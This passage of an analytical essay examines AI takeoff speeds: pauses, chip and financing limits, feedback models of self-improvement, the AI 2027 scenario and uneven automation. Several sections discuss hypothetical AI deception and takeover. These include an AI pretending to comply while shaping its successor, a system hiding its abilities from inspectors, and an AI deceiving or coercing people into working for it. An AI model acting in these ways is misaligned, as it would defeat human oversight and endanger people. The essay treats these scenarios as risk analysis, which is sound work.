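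Other critics doubt that Anthropic is the right company to lead a slowdown. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic, by staying near the front, both sets an example of caution and spurs its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

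The first of the three obstacles has shrunk since 2024, because the heads of leading companies now say publicly that AI may need to slow down. But the companies are still racing. Anthropic wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days but has accepted only 14 days on its own, as a company in a prisoner's dilemma would.

### Shortages of money, chips and power

A shortage can halt progress without anyone agreeing to stop. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that highly capable AI takes enormous investment, and that investors will stop funding it unless they expect a profit. Much of the money is now borrowed. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to global financial risks, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank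 called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expected.

Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer. Its shares fall, lenders become nervous about similar companies, and builders cancel data centres that nobody will now pay for. The largest training runs would probably be cancelled first, since they cost the most and earn nothing until they finish.

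The chips would survive a financial crash, and if a data centre's owner went bankrupt, someone could buy it cheaply and reopen it. A new owner with less debt could charge less to run existing models, so the crash might stop AI from improving while helping it to spread. A government that wanted AI for its army might also keep funding research after private investors had given up.

A limit on chip production would take effect more slowly than a crash. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter would account for about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold. Even if sales then stopped growing, four more quarters at the same level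 would raise that total by about 80%. The computing power in use would stop growing only if companies bought just enough chips to replace those that wore out.

AI can still progress with a fixed stock of chips, because researchers can find methods that need less computing power and companies can move chips from serving customers to training new models. A severe power shortage would also restrict the use of existing AI, since models need electricity to run as well as to train. A ban on training, by contrast, would leave more chips free to run existing models.

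None of this had halted progress by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's figures show slower growth than in 2023, but still a very fast 2.5-fold a year. The figures cannot show whether investors will keep paying for that growth, and the Bank of England's warning gives some reason to doubt it. A crash that slowed AI for a few years is easier to imagine than one that stopped it for good, because people would still know how to build it and somebody would eventually see a profit in using it.

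### What happens when a halt ends

While a halt lasts, it protects people from both catastrophes about as well as a technical plateau at the same level of AI capability would. Either one protects them well when capability is low but much less well when it is high.

What happens afterwards depends on what the halt stopped and what it left growing.

| What stops | What can keep growing | What may follow |
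|---|---|---|
| Use of stronger AI | Abilities inside laboratories | Firms adopt far stronger AI all at once |
| Training of stronger models | Chips, ideas and the use of existing AI | A sudden jump in the size of training runs |
| Investment | Ideas, and the use of existing AI on cheap chips | Growth as investors return |
| Supply of chips or power | Ideas and more efficient methods | Growth at the pace of new factories and power stations |

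A halt can postpone a takeoff and also make it faster. If a ban froze the size of training runs for three years, while cheaper and more plentiful chips raised the size of the largest affordable run fourfold a year, the first run after the ban could be 4³, or 64, times as large as the last one before it. This is close to the hardware overhang in Sotala's list of routes to catastrophe. The new model might be no stronger than it would have been without the ban, but people would have missed the models in between, from which they might have learned how such systems fail.

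The factor of 64 is probably too high. Companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, and a ban that covered chip production would prevent most of the build-up. Research into new ideas would be harder to stop, since researchers can test many of them on small models.

Banning the use of AI but not research into it may be worse. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that investors would keep funding stronger systems in the hope of overturning the ban, and that the temptation to release them would grow. Once the ban was lifted, society would face far more capable AI than it had tested in practice, and people would lose jobs more suddenly than under gradual automation.

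A halt can also make the next rise safer if people use the time well. Amodei believes that an extra year or two to study how to make current models reliably safe could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a halt becomes more useful as models approach the dangerous level, which is also when misjudging that level would do the most harm. A ban won by angry workers might waste the time, because people might come to distrust safety research as a step towards the machines that took their jobs, as Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge.

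Existing AI would keep spreading during a halt unless the ban or shortage also limited its use. Fragile systems could still build up towards the kind of collapse that Kasirzadeh and Vredenburgh describe. Wider use would also make stronger AI easier to adopt later. A company that had spent ten years arranging its work around a limited assistant could quickly replace it with a better one, so people might lose their influence faster after a halt than if progress had never stopped.

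Bostrom's scale works poorly when progress is interrupted. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2030, governments ban further development until 2070, and superintelligence arrives in 2071. This 41-year takeoff counts as slow, although nearly all the progress came in the final year. Premise 3 would imply a gradual loss of control, but people in 2071 would have about as little time to react as in a one-year takeoff.

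A halt is a third kind of future, and so falsifies premise 1, only if it is permanent. A temporary halt delays the outcome, which may still be a takeoff of any speed or a technical plateau that nobody had yet discovered. A permanent ban would be hard to maintain. Even a ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, and neither of OpenAI's pauses lasted more than about two weeks.

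## Takeoffs lasting months or years

Many people who now predict a "fast" or "slow" takeoff expect it to last months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes both views in *Not all short timelines are created equal*. On the fast view, AI fully automates AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work behind it, such as making chips, but the world still changes beyond recognition within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all. An argument that covers only takeoffs lasting days or decades leaves out much of the current disagreement.

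### How feedback and bottlenecks set the pace

AI that helps with AI research speeds up the development of its successors, but other parts of the work don't speed up as much. A system might think of a new training method in a minute, while testing it takes a week on thousands of chips, and having more ideas doesn't give a laboratory more chips. Some data also can't be collected any faster, such as records of how a six-month project turned out. And a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method.

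Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI self-improvement was unlikely to run at a middling speed. He expected it either to peter out or to explode, because a soft takeoff would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns" (quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*). Christiano's reply, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so progress should start accelerating early.

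A simple model gives some idea of how narrow the keyhole is. Software efficiency is the amount of AI ability that a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times it doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then doubling software efficiency also doubles the effort that goes in each month, and

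length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that reaching superintelligence takes ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
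| 0.5 | 2.00 | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years 1 month |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 year 1 month |

In this model, any r between 0.8 and 2 produces a takeoff of about one to eight years. That range is fairly wide, though Yudkowsky is right that steady growth needs r to be exactly 1. Takeoff would be faster if the first doubling took only a week. Ten doublings would then take about six weeks at an r of 1.2 and just under six months at 0.8. The real r probably falls as researchers use up the easiest ideas, and the model leaves out time spent waiting for experiments. Both would make a takeoff longer.

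*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes work by Tom Cunningham and colleagues on the economics of recursive self-improvement. They measure AI ability in points on an index kept by Epoch AI. For AI to keep speeding up algorithmic progress without other help, each extra point has to raise effective research effort by about 17% (0.154 in logarithms). From the speed-ups that people report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raises it by only about 9% (0.09 in logarithms).

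Feedback this weak would die out by itself, but it still amplifies progress from other sources, such as extra chips or staff. On a rough calculation, each improvement leads to another that is 58% as large (0.09 ÷ 0.154). An improvement from extra chips or staff therefore sets off a series of smaller ones, and the total approaches 2.4 times the original. As long as companies kept adding chips and staff, AI could advance more than twice as fast as it would without the feedback, for years, without an explosion.

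### TasteVal and research judgement

Cunningham and colleagues left for later work research taste, the judgement about which problems to tackle, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the part that concerns experiments, using eight AI research tasks in areas such as choosing training data. The model being tested could only describe experiments and read reports on them. A second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

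Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, a model needs about 17 hours to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it had doubled every 14 months.

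Models' scores at the end of the 40 hours rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no significant acceleration. Models seem to be getting much quicker at reaching a good result, but their ability to go beyond it isn't improving as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature, though they found none in the experts' submissions either. They also hid the scoring rule on four tasks, since real research seldom comes with one. The efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, but four tasks are too few to be sure of that drop.

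Choosing what to study may be harder still. Anthropic built a test from pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models picked the proposal that researchers preferred in about 60% of pairs, compared with 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing.

Even so, TasteVal changes the feedback estimate considerably. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that better experimental judgement could make algorithmic progress sustain itself across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues use, provided that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this happens only in the upper half of the range, and it doesn't happen at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The same feedback loop might therefore die out while people do a third of the research, but sustain itself after they stop. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that judgement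 improves as quickly in large laboratories as on tasks with one chip and a clear score, which may be wrong.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known scenario of a moderate takeoff is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It describes a company called OpenBrain that automates programming and then research, and gets from full automation of coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. Each new system is harder to supervise. One of them, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with its makers' but pretends to comply, and it begins to shape its successor. OpenBrain becomes a corporation of AI systems under fewer and fewer human managers, with less and less influence.

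*AI 2027* has two endings, a race and a slowdown. The team chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, though they thought a later date more likely than not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the scenario's lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median estimate to 2028 by publication, and that other team members had later medians.

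At first the evidence seemed to favour a longer takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about 18 months instead of 12. Later data suggested a pace nearer 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

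In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

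The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

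The model gave this outcome such a low probability that its occurrence is a reason to doubt the model and to check the measurement. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion. Their extrapolations put the replacement of human researchers between early 2027 and mid-2028, and most do not include any further speed-up from automation.

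In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a naive extrapolation in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met this threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who spent years defending gradual takeoff, now warns that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics.

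These revisions moved the expected start of the takeoff by a year or two in each direction but changed its length much less. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes an older forecast in which AI goes from a fifth of human jobs to all of them in about three years and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence takes about a year if software improvements can sustain themselves. Forecasts of one year and of four are both moderate on Bostrom's scale, though their authors disagree about how alarming the situation is.

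### Why danger at both ends does not prove danger in the middle

Someone could accept that moderate takeoffs are possible and reply that they must be dangerous too, since shorter and longer ones are. This doesn't follow, because different things cause the danger at each end. If s is the chance of a sudden takeover, g is the chance of a gradual loss of control, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

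combined risk = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − g)

Here are some invented figures:

| Length of takeoff | Sudden | Gradual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| Three years, if warnings work | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Three years, if they don't | 45% | 40% | 67% |
| Twenty years | 5% | 50% | 52.5% |

In both three-year cases, sudden risk falls and gradual risk rises as takeoff gets longer, as one would expect. Yet one case is much safer than either the shortest or the longest takeoff, and the other is more dangerous than both. If we know only that sudden risk never rises with length and gradual risk never falls, the combined risk at three years could be anywhere from about 10% (if each risk is 5%) to 80% (if they are 60% and 50%).

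The risks are probably not independent. A government that inspects AI systems closely may be more likely both to catch one that is plotting and to notice that its ministries can no longer manage without AI. The total risk in the pessimistic three-year case would be 45% if the two dangers overlapped as much as possible and 85% if they never occurred together. In the optimistic case, it would range from 20% to 35%. Knowing how closely the risks are linked would not settle which case is closer to the truth.

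### Time to react and time to become dependent

On a hopeful view, a takeoff lasting a few years would give people time to learn from weaker systems without letting institutions decay. They could test AI slightly below human level, see how it misbehaves and persuade governments to act. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI two years ago can probably still find some to hire, but after twenty years, few people might have learned the trade.

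On the more pessimistic reading, the same few years are too short for governments to respond but long enough for people to come to rely on AI. An AI system that hid its abilities, as in Yudkowsky's account, would also have less time to be caught than in a slower takeoff. In an example from his debate with Christiano, a system with an IQ of 200 needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. It would have to hide its abilities from inspectors for only one year if its IQ doubled every six months, but for ten years if it doubled every five years.

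How far each reading holds depends on who has to react and who becomes dependent. Companies can respond within weeks, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026. Legislation can take longer, and the law Amodei proposed was still only a proposal that November. Three years is probably too short for a whole society to hand over its hospitals, courts and farms to AI, but an AI company could come to rely on its own systems for code, security and safety research much sooner. OpenBrain does so in *AI 2027*, and the managers who could still stop Agent-4 have to rely on other AI systems' work to judge it. A moderate takeoff may therefore carry less risk of society-wide decay but still a good deal of risk inside a few laboratories.

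Lifland and colleagues lean towards the more pessimistic reading for a takeoff that begins in 2027. They think companies are not on course to make an AI researcher of that strength safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Asking for a pause makes sense only if people have time to arrange one, and they would not have time in a takeoff lasting a few days.

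### Whether one project could pull ahead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that rivals might not be able to keep each other in check even if takeoff lasts years. Kokotajlo assumed, as Christiano did at the time, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster, and estimated at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it take over the world.

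The argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should give the same advantage. Technology companies often have leads of that size. A project could keep its lead by using everyone else's published ideas while keeping its own secret, so it wouldn't need to out-invent the rest of the world combined. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb, so spies might not close the gap in time.

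One objection is that rivals would form a coalition and share their discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that sharing research is harder than agreeing on a trade embargo, because it relies on talented people talking face to face. He also argued that a successful coalition would in effect be another single project.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the original argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, saying it had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose one project is 300 ideas ahead. Rivals who gain 100 ideas a year need three years to reach its current position, but if everyone speeds up tenfold, they need less than four months. Keeping a three-year lead during such a takeoff would therefore be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. The review compares the projects to two cars pushed by a strong wind.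 When most of the acceleration comes from the wind, the leading car's lead may grow in metres while it shrinks in seconds.

The correction matters less if the leader makes most of its own progress. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage, and that it might capture a government by lobbying rather than fighting. AI systems that had already taken over the company could do the same. In METR's figures, the acceleration looks larger for Anthropic alone than when other companies' models are included. This could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, but differences in the benchmarks could also explain it.

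Kokotajlo's claim is about the ability to take over, which a project might have and never use. Still, it removes one reason for treating takeoffs lasting months or years as safe. A three-year takeoff that starts with several competing projects might not have several by the end, and a lead of a few months matters much more when those months contain decades of progress.

### A third case, or two stories at once

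A moderate takeoff is a real third case on Bostrom's scale, but it doesn't by itself rule out either catastrophe. It still ends in strong superintelligence, so AI can overpower people and can replace them. The takeoff's length alone doesn't determine whether AI also has the motive and opportunity to overpower people, or whether people can still undo their dependence on it.

The boundaries of one month and ten years are also conventions, since the time available for inspections, laws and retraining grows gradually with a takeoff's length. A moderate takeoff can change speed partway through. If AI research cannot sustain its own acceleration while people still do a third of it, but can afterwards, a four-year takeoff might consist of three and a half years in which firms and laboratories hand over their work to AI and six months in which AI surpasses everyone. The slow part would give AI systems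 the access and trust they needed for a takeover in the fast part. People would have years of warning, but mostly from systems much weaker than the ones they eventually had to control.

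## Uneven automation across kinds of work

By the end of 2026, AI had already automated some kinds of work much more than others. In 2025, as Hobbs and colleagues note, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. About sixteen months later, an AI system working with a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Over the same period, AI took over hardly any of the physical work in care homes or on building sites.

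Suppose AI goes from the level of the best mathematician to far beyond all mathematicians combined in one week of 2027, while care homes employ as many people in 2047 as they do now. That would be a fast takeoff in mathematics and no takeoff in care work. Averaging the two would not be useful. Christiano's test, which uses only world output, would probably register nothing, because mathematicians are such a small part of the economy.

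### Why AI masters some work first

AI tends to learn fastest where a computer can check the results. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Reading it nonstop at a line a second would take more than six months, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Nobody can check as easily whether a nurse has calmed a frightened patient.

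Automation also depends on data. Programmers and writers have left an enormous record of their work, while plumbers have left very little that a machine can learn from. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google built an early robot-control model in 2023 by training an existing language and vision model on 130,000 demonstrations by robots. If each lasted a minute, together they would amount to about one person's working year.

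Physical work also seems hard for machines in its own right. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some tasks people find hard, such as playing chess, are easy for machines, while some that people do without thinking, such as picking up the chess pieces, are difficult for them. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* explains this by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for a very long time, so evolution has made people extremely good at both. The general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for evolution to have refined it much, so it is easier for a machine to match. But AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. The famous examples may be a biased sample, since people seldom remark on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

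Law and liability can prevent or delay the use of AI even for work it can do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions bans on legal advice from AI, and clinical trials that take years however quickly AI discovers a drug. *GATE* (2025) lists rules protecting the work of lawyers and judges among the bottlenecks that its economic model of automation leaves out. Unlike the other causes of uneven automation, these rules are choices that a parliament could quickly reverse.

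Several causes often apply at once. An electrician rewiring an old house has no standard plan to follow, works in spaces that are hard to reach, and may need a licence. Most of the faults that matter will not show up until years later.

### What AI could and could not do in 2026

Research is harder to check than a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study for the CRUX project, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one result 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

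The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, but they lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data, saw them fail, and concluded that no such method would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers gave both agents much of the criticism that human experts would later make, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again, as they needed to. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

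Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in a similar way, but companies have since released stronger models. Evidence from October is a little more favourable. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers assessed five papers by AI agents and mostly placed them at or near the level of a conference workshop, below the main programme. Both rated the papers' correctness well above their novelty. It is hard to know how far to trust these verdicts, because Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether AI reviewers recognise good research. Their own AI reviewers had seen only bad papers and had rejected nearly all of them.

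The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't contradict the CRUX result. A person chose the problem and, by his own account, guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, as Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The goal was also fixed in advance, so it was clear what would count as success.

Robots show the same unevenness on a smaller scale. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, then attempted ten new scenes with the notes and code it had written. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and the runner-up in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra never failed at the toy piano or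 the abacus. But in 90 combined attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real robots add problems of speed and cost. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on one benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, much more than a household would need to pay a person.

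### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a project takes 100 days and consists of tasks that all have to be done, one after another. If AI makes 90 days' worth of them instant, the other ten days remain, and the project goes ten times faster. If *a* is the share of the original time that AI eliminates, then

greatest speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Greatest speed-up |
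|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

Once AI does its part of a project quickly, speeding that part up further hardly helps. If AI does 90% of the project a hundred times faster, the whole project goes 9.2 times faster, and if AI did that part instantly, the project would go ten times faster. In AI research, if engineering took 80% of the time and people still had to do everything else, perfect engineering agents could speed the work up at most fivefold.

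The formula also implies that each further percentage point speeds up the project more than the last. Going from 49% to 50% makes the project about 2% faster, but going from 98% to 99% doubles its speed. AI could therefore take over work at a steady rate for decades, with most of the acceleration coming in the last few years. This would look like a slow takeoff until near the end and then a fast one, even though AI's abilities never jumped.

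### How easily tasks substitute for one another

An economy is more flexible than a project, because people can buy less of whatever stays expensive. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, people need things in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below 1, every task is a "weak link", so total output stays finite even with an unlimited supply of some tasks. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of just one task makes output unlimited.

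Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They start from Baumol's cost disease. As farming became much more productive, food became cheap and agriculture's share of the economy shrank, while spending moved to services that improve slowly. Growth may therefore depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

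Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much output would rise if AI performed some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If *s* is those tasks' share of total costs, then

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of costs that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
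| One third (roughly half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%, and doing a third of all work at no cost would raise it by less than a fifth.

At a σ of 0.5, the formula matches the one for the 100-day project, but the assumptions differ. In the project, someone freed from the automated tasks spends the time on the others, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's calculation the displaced workers do nothing. If labour were the only input and everyone whose work AI had taken over could move to the remaining tenth, ten times as many people would do that work. Output at a σ of 0.3 would then rise 27-fold, not 2.7-fold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly concludes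 that partial automation could bring a very large one-off gain despite substantial bottlenecks. But lawyers can't quickly retrain as electricians, so the actual gain in the first few years would probably be nearer 2.7-fold.

Nobody knows the value of σ for the tasks that AI will take over. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. σ measures substitution between tasks, which is a different quantity, but if it had the same range, making a third of the economy's work free would multiply output by 1.4 to 15. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) expect the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. They find that this unevenness does little to hold back total growth if buyers switch easily between sectors,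 or if workers and capital can move freely.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. They suggest such tasks might include running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

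The simulations depend on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". For American business as a whole, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if ChatGPT's automation rates are twice the true ones. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in their fastest scenario. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor instead expects at least 30%, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

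Even if the lower growth forecasts are right, they are weak evidence about safety. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, points out that total output can grow slowly while large parts of the economy change radically. For example, output could grow by 3% a year while AI ran every bank and newspaper.

### What people keep when AI still needs them

Uneven automation weakens the case for gradual loss of control, because people whose work is essential can bargain. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because what machines produce becomes so cheap that most spending goes on the few tasks only people can do. A state that taxed those wages would have a reason to keep its citizens content, whereas Kulveit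 and colleagues expect states to lose that reason. Essential workers could also strike, which would be hard to ignore if, for example, only they could repair the power grid.

The example holds only if tasks are weak links and automation proceeds at the right pace. If machines eventually do everything, all income goes to the machines' owners.

High wages may not bring political influence either. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "Digital-Only AI" variant of their scenario in which rapid progress continues to 2030. They score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 being roughly human level. Here AI reaches 4 for language, problem solving and creativity, but stays at its 2025 score of 2 for handling objects and for robotic intelligence. People would still nurse, build and repair, but AI could draft laws, manage investments and write most of what people read. Workers could therefore keep their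 jobs and wages while having less and less say in what their institutions did.

If AI automated only digital work, people would keep one important check on their government. Arresting people and guarding buildings is physical work, so the government could not replace its police with robots, and officers could still refuse an order. People would therefore be better protected against coercion than against the slower loss of influence over culture and administration.

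### A takeover needs only a few kinds of work

Weak links offer much less protection against a sudden takeover. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. Building a car requires every part, so an attacker can stop the factory by destroying one of them. Jones's example is a person who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If a country relies on 50 systems, and each has an independent 99% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%.

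However, an AI system could destroy things more easily than it could rule them. If only digital work had been automated, a system that had seized the world's computers would still depend on people to run power stations and build the factories that make replacement chips. Killing those people would soon shut the system down. Uneven automation therefore rules out a takeover in which everyone dies at once, for as long as robots can't do that work.

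People's control over physical work does not rule out a takeover in which they keep working for AI because it pays, deceives or threatens them. Most of them might not know whom they were working for. Their control would help only if they realised what was happening and agreed to stop. A system as patient as the one Yudkowsky describes could also wait until robots were good enough to replace them. If it were doing most of the world's AI research, it could help make that happen sooner.

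### Which order of automation would be safe

To avoid both catastrophe scenarios, people would have to keep control of two kinds of work. One is work that provides the means to overpower them, such as hacking, weapons development and AI research. The other is work through which they restrain their own institutions, such as soldiering, judging and running ministries.

| What AI takes over first | Means for a takeover | People's hold on institutions |
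|---|---|---|
| Software, hacking and AI research | Arrive early | Survives for a time through physical work |
| Care, construction and farming | Arrive late | Manual workers lose wages and the power to strike, but people still govern |
| Administration, media and policing | AI gains access to institutions even if its abilities are modest | Weakens early |
| Mathematics, translation and weather forecasting | Arrive late, if these skills can develop alone | Largely intact |

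The bottom row comes closest to falling outside both stories. Unfortunately, AI skills tend to arrive together. Across 21 language models, Playground found that those with better coding scores usually also controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). A model that can find software flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit. The order in 2026 looks most like the top row, since AI is strongest in software and in mathematics that a computer can check.

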